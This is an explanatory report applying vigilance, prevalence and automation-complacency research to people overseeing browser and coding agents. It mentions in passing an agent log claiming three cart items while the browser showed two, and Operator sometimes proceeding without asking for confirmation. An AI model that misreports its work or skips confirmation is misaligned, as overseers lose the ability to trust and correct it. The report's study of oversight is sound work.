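Other researchers explain the withdrawal of effort with an opportunity-cost model, in which people weigh the value of continuing to watch against the value of doing something else, often without being aware of it. A person with an agent in one browser tab and their email in another has an attractive alternative one click away. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe two sets of experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the decline in performance and the drift to other activities. But rewards can produce only a brief improvement, and Norman Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Both should have worked better if watchers were simply holding back effort.

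Thomson and colleagues proposed a compromise called resource control. In this theory, watchers keep the same mental capacity throughout, but their control over it weakens and their attention returns to its default state of mind-wandering. This explains lapses without assuming that capacity runs out, though Hemmerich and colleagues note that the reason for the weakening remains rather abstract. The theory also doesn't explain the stricter criterion, which needs another explanation, such as watchers adjusting to how seldom signals appear. Hemmerich and colleagues, like Klein and Feltmate, doubt that one theory can cover every case. The curves support this view, since watchers' criteria become stricter as their lapses increase in the same watch.

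### What each cause would call for in an agent viewer

If a user's sensitivity has fallen, the viewing software needs to make errors clearer. It could show the dates the agent selected in large type beside the dates the user asked for. The user would then not have to search for small text or remember the request, which matters if fading memory lowers sensitivity.

A user whose criterion has become stricter may notice that the month looks odd and let the agent continue anyway. The aim in this case is to lower the user's threshold for stopping the agent, for example with a pause button that loses no work, so that a false alarm delays the task by only a few seconds. In the hotel test, moving c from 0.82 back to 0.30 would raise the hit rate from 70% to 85%, but it would also raise the average number of needless stops per 40 correct screens from 0.6 to 2. Most people would accept the extra stops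 before paying for a non-refundable room, though perhaps not while the agent is only comparing prices.

Larger type and an easier pause button do little for a user whose attention has lapsed, because that user is not taking in the page. The interface has to help the user's attention recover first. In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call or a half-hour break reduced or removed the decrement, so an interruption or a rest might work where a reminder to concentrate would not. The recent experiments suggest that lapses and the stricter criterion deserve more design effort than the loss of sensitivity, unless watching an agent depends heavily on memory. OpenAI's watch mode could not rule out lapses, because a person can scroll through a page while thinking about something else.

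## What an agent's screen asks of the person watching

How far detection falls, and whether watchers lose sensitivity, depends partly on what they have to watch. A radar operator looks for a faint blip, while a person following the Porto booking looks for a legible date in the wrong month. Psychologists began classifying vigilance tasks by features like these in the 1970s, but their experiments used tones, lights and digits, so applying the classification to agent watching is an inference. Researchers have since recorded what people overseeing browser agents missed and what drew their attention, but not how their detection changed with time on task.

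### Event rate and memory

At a symposium in 1976, Parasuraman and Davies classified tasks by how fast events arrive and by whether the watcher has to remember what a normal event is like. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is visible at once, such as two lines that should be the same length. In a successive task, the watcher compares each event with a standard held in memory. Klein and Feltmate report that sensitivity fell only in some of the tasks that were both successive and fast, with an event at least every 2.5 seconds. It seemed to make no difference whether people watched or listened, or how many sources they had to follow.

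Parasuraman tested the idea with sounds in 1979. In the simultaneous version, people heard bursts of noise and listened for one that contained a tone. In the successive version, every sound was a tone and they listened for one slightly louder than usual. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, but d′ declined only when people had to remember the usual loudness and the sounds came at the faster rate. In a similar test with two lights, d′ fell when both dimmed together, which people could notice only by remembering the usual brightness, but held steady when only one dimmed.

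Browser agents are slow by this standard. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people each completed 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or take over from. The agent averaged 7.1 steps in 93 seconds on set tasks and 6.1 steps in 72 seconds on tasks the participants chose. Both rates are about five steps a minute, a third of the rate in Parasuraman's slow condition. If each step counts as one event, the classification predicts that people watching an agent will keep their sensitivity but become more reluctant to report errors. The psychologist Michael Posner speculated that slow tasks mainly reduce general alertness, while fast ones make the brain less efficient at processing signals that resemble the events it keeps seeing.

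But steps are a crude unit, because one click can bring up a page with 20 hotels, each with a price, a location and a cancellation policy. Steps also arrive unevenly, whereas the laboratory sounds came at a fixed pace. An agent may wait 15 seconds for a page to load and then fill in four fields in quick succession. The classification has no category for an uneven pace, and an average of five steps a minute is a poor guide to the few seconds in which the agent fills in the form.

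The layout affects whether the task depends on memory. Checking the dates is a simultaneous task while the request stays in view beside the browser. It becomes a successive task, in which the user has to remember the dates, if the request scrolls away or the user enlarges the browser over it. The same booking can switch between the two within a minute.

The memory load may matter mostly because it slows people down. In *Examining the Role of Task Requirements*, Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues (2018) showed 57 students 1,200 pairs of coloured letters over 40 minutes, 40 of which required a response. The students had to move their eyes to read both letters in a pair. One group looked for pairs that differed in letter or colour, while the other had to remember a particular combination, a red "p" with a blue "d". The two groups' declines differed in size only when the researchers applied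 a response deadline in their analysis.

Eye tracking suggested why a deadline could make the difference. As the watch went on, students in both groups took longer to move from the first letter to the second, and also took longer to respond after reading the second. The researchers attribute the delays to interruptions in thought, each lasting tens of milliseconds, which become more frequent and accumulate in the later stages of a judgement. If so, a task with more stages would be more likely to run past a cutoff, even if the watcher eventually gets the right answer.

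Checking an agent's dates also involves several stages, and the watcher has to finish before the agent's next click. At five steps a minute, that leaves about 12 seconds, compared with two seconds for each pair of letters. The extra delay would matter most when the agent fills in several fields in quick succession or is about to do something irreversible.

### Errors of meaning

By the 1990s, researchers suspected that the kind of difference people were looking for also mattered. In the 1995 meta-analysis that shifted opinion back towards losses of sensitivity, See and colleagues separated sensory tasks, in which the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols. They used 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, with 138 experimental conditions in total. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity between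 the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average was 0.71, which is a large effect by the usual conventions but can't be converted into a number of missed errors.

Klein and Feltmate reproduce the averages for each type of task, which cover 136 of the conditions. The number of conditions is in brackets.

| | Sensory signals | Symbolic signals |
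|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous, slow** | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| **Simultaneous, fast** | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
| **Successive, slow** | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| **Successive, fast** | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

Watching an agent is a slow, symbolic task, so it belongs in the right-hand column of the table. The effect is 0.78, one of the largest in the table, if the user has to remember the request, and zero if the request is in view. These two numbers rest on only four conditions in total, so they are weak evidence for keeping the request on the screen. Only the symbolic tasks that were simultaneous and fast have a reasonable number of conditions behind them, and browser agents aren't fast.

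See and colleagues also modelled how the loss of sensitivity changed with event rate. For simultaneous symbolic tasks, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 0.5 at the fastest. For symbolic tasks that relied on memory, it fell slightly as events sped up. If these results hold, slowing an agent down would protect the user's sensitivity only while the request was visible. The comparison is too weak to base a product design on, because the memory half rests on only eight conditions.

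The table also fits poorly with Parasuraman and Davies' classification. It shows the largest loss of sensitivity in slow, simultaneous sensory tasks, where they predicted none. But See and colleagues' effect sizes depend on the ordinary measures of sensitivity, which can fall merely because watchers' attention lapses.

This problem is probably worse for symbols. Gyles and colleagues point out that signal detection theory assumes graded evidence, as when one flash looks slightly brighter than another. In some symbolic tasks, people judge whether two digits differ by at most one. Anyone who has read the digits properly knows the answer, so most mistakes must be guesses or slips, and a fall in d′ may not mean that people have become worse at telling signals from other events. The month in a booking form is similar, because "April" doesn't look more like "March" after half an hour. A user who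 has read the month and remembers the request will know if it is wrong. A user who doesn't respond to a wrong month has most likely not read it, forgotten what it should be, or decided to ignore the error.

Some tasks that researchers called symbolic may have tested eyesight. Klein and Feltmate give the example of a task in which people looked for a zero among blurred digits. Gyles and colleagues cite another in which people looked for lowercase letters among capitals. The decline was steeper when the letters appeared away from the centre of vision or with distracting characters around them, which suggests that they were hard to see. A small date in the corner of a streamed browser window could also be hard to see, so the user's task is purely symbolic only if the text is easy to read.

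Experiments with clear symbols have produced inconsistent results. In 1984, Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits. When the signal was a pair differing by no more than one, detection fell with time. When the two digits also had to add up to a number between 4 and 14, detection gradually rose. Another group could not reproduce this improvement, and See and colleagues thought it might occur only under very particular conditions. Several studies found little or no effect of time, and others found ordinary decrements. In some versions of the 1984 task, hits fell by 10 percentage points or more from the first 20 minutes to the second.

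The security task described earlier is one of the flat results. Hits barely changed, and response times averaged 819 milliseconds in the first four minutes and 816 in the last four. Gyles and colleagues suggest that participants may have read only some of the four numbers at first and learned to take in more, which would explain why their judgements became slightly more accurate. People who use the same agent every week might likewise learn where on the page the important details are, and this practice would partly offset the decrement, at least on familiar sites.

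Watching an agent also requires more interpretation than these number tasks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of people overseeing a coding agent, participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some had run only generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, while others had seen evidence of it and misinterpreted it. The difficulty of interpreting that evidence would have been present in the first minute as well as the fortieth.

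Laboratory tasks also have a right answer that the experimenter sets in advance. Some of the errors that participants corrected in Guo and colleagues' study were similarly clear from the instructions, such as when the agent ignored a request for shoes under $100 or for the weather in Pittsburgh. But participants also stepped in over preferences they had never stated. Someone who asked the agent to buy toothpaste might think about the brand only when the agent picked one. In such cases the watcher is still deciding what counts as an error while watching for one, so a hit rate is hard to define, let alone track over time.

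### Errors that stay and errors that pass

In his 1971 book *Decision and Stress*, Broadbent also distinguished brief signals from lasting ones. He expected sensitivity to brief signals to fall when events came quickly, and only the criterion for reporting a signal to become stricter when events came slowly. He concluded that detection did not decline when signals stayed in view.

The wrong date in the Porto booking is a lasting signal because it stays in the form and appears again above the search results and on the payment page. A click on "Pay" is a brief signal, since the button may be on screen for only a second or two before the agent presses it, and the user can't stop the payment afterwards. The products described earlier mostly ask the user to confirm such clicks or take over, which turns a brief signal into a lasting one. In OpenAI's tests, though, the agent sometimes went ahead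 without asking.

Tiredness should reduce detection less when an error stays visible across several pages. Suppose a fresh user has a 50% chance of noticing the wrong month on any one page, and a tired user has a 40% chance. If the date appears on only one page, the gap between them is 10 percentage points. If it appears on five pages and each gives an independent chance, the fresh user notices the error 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵) and the tired user 92% (1 − 0.6⁵), so the gap is about half as big. This is probably too optimistic for the Porto user, because someone who glanced at "12–14" on the first page and took it for the right date is unlikely to read it afresh on the next four.

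Broadbent's conclusion means only that people don't get worse at finding lasting errors; they may still miss them. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an agent whose interface puts a text log next to a live view of the browser. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, 10 of 12 ended with a wrong answer. These were lasting errors, because the participants could have gone back through the log and the saved screenshots.

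Another of their tasks produced a kind of error that doesn't fit the distinction between brief and lasting signals. Participants asked the agent for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and five of ten attempts went wrong, mostly because the agent never scrolled down to the site's appetizer section. The section's heading was visible, but nothing on the screen was incorrect. To catch this error, a watcher has to notice something the agent hasn't done, and the omission doesn't appear at a particular moment, as the jump of Mackworth's pointer did.

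### Following several panels at once

An agent's interface usually spreads the evidence across the page itself, a running account of the agent's steps, often a plan, and perhaps other tabs. Parasuraman found that the number of sources made no difference to the loss of sensitivity over time, but that doesn't mean people watch four panels as well as one.

One participant in a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues trusted an agent's log when it was wrong. The agent was filling a shopping cart at a pizzeria, and the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items in the cart, but the browser next to it showed two. The participant could have caught the error by watching the live view, but the log was easier to read.

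The fullest study of people watching a browser agent is about dark patterns, deceptive designs that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites resembling popular shops, social networks and video services, each with one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing data or an extra item slipped into the cart. They recruited 22 people without telling them what the study was about. Each person did the tasks on eight sites and watched recordings of the agent Operator doing the tasks on the other eight. While watching, participants could pause the video, let it play on to approve the agent's actions, or skip the rest to reject them. After each task they filled in a questionnaire and explained their reasoning.

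Participants avoided more of the manipulations when watching the agent than when working alone. Tang and colleagues write that participants did better when watching in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows them doing better in 10, equally well in 4 and worse in 2. Across all the tasks, the avoidance rate averages 72% for working alone and 85% for watching. Each percentage for a single task comes from about 11 people, so one person changes it by about nine points. In the two tasks where participants did worse when watching, the gaps were 9 and 15 points, a difference of one participant and about two participants respectively.

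Much of the advantage may come from Operator itself. When tested without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other 5. With people watching, the average avoidance rate on those 11 was 98%. The 5 that Operator asked about are a better test of what a watcher adds, because it left those decisions to a person.

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching |
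|---|---|---|
| **Pre-selected setting** | 33% | 80% |
| **Confusingly worded question** | 45% | 82% |
| **Forced communication or disclosure** | 25% | 50% |
| **Registration that only seems compulsory** | 40% | 25% |
| **Hidden information** | 20% | 33% |

Watching still comes out ahead on average, at 54% against 33%, but nearly half the manipulations got past the watcher.

The design of the study also favoured cautious people. Participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and this counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they hadn't spotted it. Every website contained a manipulation, so someone who rejected all eight recordings would have had a perfect score. Without websites free of manipulation, there is no false alarm rate, so the results can't be used to separate better sensitivity from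 a greater readiness to stop.

Participants' reports of their own awareness suggest a greater readiness to stop. They avoided more manipulation when watching the agent than when working alone, yet they reported noticing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when alone. This could be partly because Operator bypassed some of the traps, leaving less to notice. But several participants also described looking only at what the agent had chosen. Four paid attention to the selected product and overlooked manipulative claims attached to others. Two inspected only the tab the agent had opened. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones."

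The layout also made watching harder, because the recordings showed Operator's written plan in one panel and the browser in another. Most participants moved back and forth between them, though some followed only the plan. Eight described this switching, and they often missed actions because the page changed too quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed the agent had picked a product because it was the cheapest, but wanted confirmation. People aren't checking the page while they work out what the agent is doing, and this problem exists from the first minute, before any vigilance decrement could set in.

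When Operator asked for approval, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it had done. Between such requests, they tended to accept its choices without much thought. This may be partly because they were watching recordings, so nobody's money or data was at stake and they couldn't correct the agent partway through. People watching an agent make their own booking have more reason to pay attention, but the choices between approval requests will seem just as routine to them.

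### No measurements by the minute

No published study appears to have measured how detection changes from minute to minute in people watching a browser agent. Tang and colleagues varied the order of the tasks to even out fatigue and learning. This suited their comparison of watching with working alone, but it means their results don't measure the effect of time on task. Their sessions lasted about an hour, with a questionnaire and an interview after every task, so nobody watched for long without a break. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted only right and wrong results at the end of each attempt.

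Guo and colleagues come closest to recording timing, because they logged the step at which each user stepped in. They found four styles. Some users rarely intervened, some intervened often and traded control back and forth with the agent, some made brief corrections relatively early and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the job themselves. The late takeovers aren't necessarily evidence of slow detection, because the logs record when people acted but not which errors they overlooked. A user who takes over at the end may have planned all along to enter the payment details themselves.

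Companies could look for declining attention in their own usage data. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, whether their review time fails to grow as the agent's work gets more complicated, and whether they disagree with the agent less over time. Any of these could be a sign of fading attention, but they could also occur because users read faster with practice or because the agent has improved. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to plant errors at known times, both early and late in a session, among many screens without errors. They would also need to decide in advance how long each error stays visible and when it is too late to stop it.

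## Why rare errors are missed

If errors are rare enough, a person watching an agent can miss most of them in the first minute of a session, before getting tired. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People report a smaller share of errors when errors make up a smaller share of events. The effect is separate from the vigilance decrement, though part of the decrement may come from watchers gradually learning how rare errors are. Most of the evidence comes from people searching pictures for letters, tools or weapons, so applying the effect to a live browser screen is an inference. The closest evidence about agents comes from people checking a coding agent's work.

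### Rare targets in visual search

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to search for targets in displays somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons of low target prevalence (1–30%) with higher prevalence (40–60%), drawn from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Radiologists and security officers were no less susceptible than novices. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that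 qualified.

People also tend to miss a particular kind of target more often when it is rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed a huge set of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise.

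Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, avoided that problem by randomly choosing T or L as the rare letter for each person. The rare letter appeared in 10% of the displays and the common one in 40%. People found 37% of the rare letters and 41% of the common ones. This gap was much smaller than in the game, but the rare letter was also far more common than the game's rarest items. An agent can make many kinds of mistakes, so a person may very rarely see it get the month wrong, even if it often makes other mistakes.

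### The best threshold for a rare error

A watcher who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should let many rare errors through. Let p be the prevalence of errors and x the evidence that something is wrong, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. Dividing the height of the error curve by the height of the other curve gives e^(d′x), which is how many times likelier that evidence is on a wrong screen than on a right one. But right screens outnumber wrong ones by (1 − p) to p. The screen is therefore more likely wrong than right only if

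p e^(d′x) > 1 − p

Taking logarithms and dividing by d′ gives the criterion that produces the fewest misses and false alarms in total:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c), where Φ is again the area of a standard bell curve below the value in brackets. With the sensitivity of 2.68 from the invented hotel test, the results are:

| Prevalence of errors | Best criterion | Hit rate | False alarms per 1,000 correct screens |
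|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0 | 91% | 90 |
| **10%** | 0.82 | 70% | 15 |
| **1%** | 1.71 | 35% | 1 |
| **0.1%** | 2.58 | 11% | 0.04 |

The watcher is equally good at telling the agent's errors from its correct actions in every row. When 0.1% of screens contain an error, watching hardly reduces the number of mistakes the user makes. A user who never stopped the agent would make one mistake per 1,000 screens, while the best possible watcher would make 0.94.

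In the hotel test, 100 of the 1,100 screens had wrong dates, a prevalence of about 9%. Users at first missed 15 of them and raised 50 false alarms, for a total of 65 mistakes. After their criterion rose to 0.82, they missed 30 wrong dates but raised only 16 false alarms, so their total fell to 46.

Of course, a needless pause and a non-refundable room in the wrong month are not equally bad. If a miss costs K times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes

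c = ln[(1 − p)/(Kp)] / d′

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a needless stop (K = 100) and prevalence is 1%, the greater harm of a miss almost exactly offsets the rarity of errors. The best criterion returns to about zero and the hit rate to about 91%. But the user would then stop the agent on 9% of correct screens, or about ten needless stops for every error caught. Few people would tolerate that for long, even if it were optimal. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the hit rate at the best criterion falls to about 68%, even with K = 100.

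### Strict judgement, early quitting or a slip of the finger

The calculation gives a good reason for missing rare errors, but people may miss them for other reasons. Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people who keep finding nothing start to end each search too soon. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many people saw the target but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit.

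Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, food, clothing and birds. Ten of them could press an extra key to correct their previous answer.

| Displays containing a tool | Missed without a correction key | Missed with a correction key |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 10% | 4% |
| **10%** | 19% | 10% |
| **2%** | 31% | 10% |

Before their corrections, the second group had missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools, much like the first. They evidently noticed many of them a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves. That conclusion is too strong, because with only ten people, an increase from 4% to 10% could be real and still not be statistically significant.

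The first group's results also look just like a stricter criterion. Their false alarm rates were 0.70%, 0.22% and 0.06%. Combined with their misses, these give a d′ of about 3.7 at every prevalence, while c rises from 0.59 to 0.99 to 1.37. Each value is based on only a handful of false alarms, but the pattern shows that a habit of pressing "absent" can look like a change in judgement. Someone following a live view has no "absent" key to press by mistake, but a person approving one agent action after another has a habitual response and may spot the wrong month just after clicking "approve".

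Eye tracking gives better evidence that people stop searching too early. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which 10% of displays contained a target, and in 76% of misses people had never looked at the target. But slowing people down may not be enough. Fleck and Mitroff describe a follow-up in which Wolfe and colleagues penalised very fast answers, and people still missed many rare targets.

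Becker and colleagues tested whether people miss rare targets more often only because they stop searching early, using a display that nobody could quit. For 24 minutes, 24 letter-like shapes drifted across the screen, and participants pressed a key only when they saw a target. A target appeared in either 10% or 40% of the six-second periods. Other participants searched still displays. Rarity lowered detection by about five percentage points overall, with no significant difference between moving and still displays, and people found only 37% of the rare moving targets. Becker and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, people may demand more evidence about each item, or fewer items may attract their attention.

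Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, also found a prevalence effect when people watched for events instead of objects. Participants watched discs fade in and out and looked for one that stayed faint too long. This task is a little closer to watching an agent, which moves on whether or not the user has finished reading.

In the drifting display, people mostly detected targets near the upper centre, as if they had watched that area and waited for items to pass. A user who watches a browser window this way might never look at a date near its edge. However, agents are slow enough to allow a more careful search. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and they cite a study in which prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Searches in their own experiment averaged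 less than three seconds. An agent that takes 12 seconds over each step allows more time than the experiment but less than radiologists usually take, so haste may contribute less to missed errors than it did in the laboratory.

### Learning how rare the errors are

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, studied how the prevalence of signals affects detection during a continuous watch. Participants saw a row of six discs every two seconds for 40 minutes and looked for a signal, a disc slightly larger than the others. Five groups had signals on 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the displays. The groups with more signals detected a larger share of them and made more false reports, while prevalence did not seem to affect d′. Participants therefore used a stricter criterion when signals were rarer. Klein and Feltmate describe the opposite, a shift from liberal to conservative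 as signals became more common, but this can't be right because they also report that hits and false alarms both increased.

They add that participants' criteria became somewhat stricter during the watch, especially when signals were rare, while d′ stayed the same. One explanation is that watchers expect too many signals at first and gradually learn the true rate. In the table above, someone who first expects errors on half the screens and then learns that the true figure is 10% should raise their criterion from 0 to 0.82. Their hit rate would fall from 91% to 70% even if they weren't tired.

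Gyles and colleagues think that watchers probably do adapt in this way, and that stricter criteria account for most of the fall in detection in studies that separate the causes. People also become less likely to guess "signal" during a lapse. In *Manipulating the Response Criterion in Visual Monitoring*, detection fell over the session as usual when one event in ten was a signal throughout. The criterion rose markedly in that condition but stayed low when signals were more common or their frequency changed during the session.

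However, learning how rare signals are can't explain the whole decrement. A half-hour break restored performance in Norman Mackworth's experiments, and people are unlikely to forget the signal rate in that time. Learning the rate also doesn't explain why people take in less of the display. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, Skinner, Ruacho and colleagues (2025) tested 56 people with targets on 10%, 15% and 20% of events. People's criteria for reporting a target became stricter over time, but d′ also fell, and it was higher when targets were more common. Since lapses in attention lower the calculated d′, frequent targets may have helped people stay attentive.

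*False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that searchers try to make equal numbers of misses and false alarms, which is a simpler rule than minimising their mistakes. A person who manages this reports errors exactly as often as they occur, which is a form of probability matching. With a d′ of 2.68, the rule gives hit rates of about 77%, 53% and 30% at prevalences of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A watcher who followed it would catch more errors than one who minimised mistakes, but would still miss most errors at 0.1% prevalence.

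Either strategy requires some idea of how common errors are. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when researchers told people after every display whether they had answered correctly. When targets are rare, people mostly learn from this feedback that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and broadened their idea of a target as targets became scarce.

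The prevalence effect may be weaker for an agent's user than in many of these experiments, because nobody tells the user after each screen whether it was right. The user still learns something from each trip that goes as planned, but may not discover a wrong hotel date for weeks and may never discover that the agent overlooked a cheaper room. Experience will therefore tend to make the agent seem more reliable than it is.

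### Thirty-six people checking a coding agent

Expectations seem to have affected participants in *Looks Fine to Me*, the October 2026 coding-agent study. Each of the 36 participants completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed the automatic checks, and one that passed them despite a silent defect. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

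In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, but its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not have exposed the defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. A third of the tasks contained one, so rarity alone doesn't explain this poor result. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects in tasks directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that each result changed what they expected next.

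Only six people contributed to the group of 11, though. Participants also resolved about two in five silent defects whether these came before or after the visible failure in the same round. Those who had not yet seen that round's failure therefore did much better than those who had seen it and then a correct task. If the failure had only made people more careful for a while, the second group should have returned to the level of the first, not fallen far below it. Success rates ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, but the difference between 12 of 24 and 1 of 11 remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

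Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%). In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks.

Between rounds, the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. Participants then resolved 51% of silent defects (18 of 35), up from 28% (10 of 36). They ran extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better and more often understood the results. One participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap in the tasks. Practice may also have contributed, and the study had no comparison group that went without the results. In the search experiments, people mostly learned from feedback that targets were rare, whereas here many participants learned that they had just missed a defect.

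Participants in this study reviewed finished code. They could run tests and reread the requirements for as long as they liked, and those who found a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task. People watching a live screen have only seconds before the view changes.

### When the agent gets better

When an agent makes fewer errors, its user is more likely to miss each one. In OpenAI's test of Operator without safeguards, it made 13 errors in 100 tasks. If each task took seven steps, about the average for set tasks in Guo and colleagues' study of another agent, roughly one step in 54 introduced an error. At a d′ of 2.68, a user who tried to keep the total number of misses and false alarms as low as possible would catch 44% of the errors. If the agent made a tenth as many errors, the same user would catch only 16%. This calculation leaves out people's tendency to check a reliable machine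 less, which would lead them to miss more.

The better agent is still safer, since the user misses about 11 errors per 1,000 tasks instead of 72. But that is less than a sevenfold drop, even though the agent makes a tenth as many errors. To keep catching 44% of errors, the user would have to treat a miss as ten times as bad as before, and would stop the agent needlessly about 3 times for every error caught, up from about 0.3.

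The user would also have fewer chances to learn the true error rate, because they would notice about two of the 13 errors in 1,000 tasks. If they judged the agent by those two, they would overestimate its reliability and become even more reluctant to stop it, unless someone planted extra errors to keep them expecting mistakes.

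## What happened when people monitored automated systems

Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system that has usually worked. It can make even a fresh observer miss an agent's mistakes that are easy to see. Researchers have studied both complacency and the vigilance decrement in people supervising simulated aircraft systems, self-driving cars and drones. These tasks are closer to watching an agent than a clock test is, because a machine does the work and the person looks for its failures. None of them involved a browser agent, so applying the results to a live view is an inference.

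### A steady machine and other work to do

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In the study, 40 people worked through four 30-minute sessions of a simple flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

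After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The prevalence effect can't easily explain this, because the two groups faced about the same number of failures on average if the constant group was split evenly between low and high reliability. People seem to have stopped checking when reliability stayed constant, without changes to remind them to look.

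The difference disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. They then detected failures very efficiently, whatever the automation's record. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

Browser agents designed to keep working while the user does something else create this situation. A user who answers email during the Porto booking is in much the same position as someone steering a simulated aircraft while also having to check a gauge. A user who only watches the agent should be less prone to complacency, but half an hour of watching with nothing else to do provides the classic conditions for a vigilance decrement.

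An agent's reliability probably varies too, since it may handle one hotel site perfectly and struggle with the next. This variation might keep users alert if they noticed it. But a user may see only a few failures in a month, while the participants in the flight simulation had many to learn from.

### One failure, early or late

In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people would notice a single automation failure, which came early in the session for some and late for others. More people caught the early failure.

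This is much closer to an agent session with one error. The Porto user has seen no earlier mistake that would make them more alert, and if they miss this one, there won't be a second to catch. In most other monitoring experiments, participants who notice one failure learn that more may follow.

The drawback is that each person provides only a single yes or no, so researchers have to compare groups. Suppose 80% of people would catch an early error and 60% a late one. Researchers would need about 160 people, 80 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The studies described earlier, in which people supervised agents, had 12 to 36 participants each.

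A late failure also comes after a longer run of correct work. Fewer people may catch it because their attention has faded, because they have come to trust the machine, or both. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some participants a rest just before the late failure. A rest should restore their attention, but they would still remember that the machine had not yet failed.

### Looking less often and noticing less

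Complacency mainly affects how often people look, while the vigilance decrement can also affect what they notice when they look. The chance that someone catches an error is roughly the chance that they look while it is visible, multiplied by the chance that they then notice it.

Suppose a wrong date stays on screen for 24 seconds, about two steps of an agent's work, and the user glances at the live view at regular intervals while writing emails. These figures are invented:

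| | Time between glances | Chance of a glance in time | Chance of noticing | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New user, fresh** | 40 seconds | 60% | 85% | 51% |
| **Complacent user, fresh** | 2 minutes | 20% | 85% | 17% |
| **New user, tired** | 40 seconds | 60% | 70% | 42% |

A break would help a tired user but not a complacent one, who may check very little from the start of a session because the agent has made three months of correct bookings. In the flight simulation, complacency took about 20 minutes to appear, presumably because participants first had to learn how the automation behaved. Complacency can therefore look like a vigilance decrement on a graph of detection against time, even though the cause is growing trust.

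The agent studies found some signs of complacency. For example, the coding agent's users missed more defects after it had done a task correctly, and Operator's viewers accepted most of what it did between approval requests. But neither group had long experience with their agent, and the viewers had nothing else to do, so these results don't show how regular users behave when they have other work.

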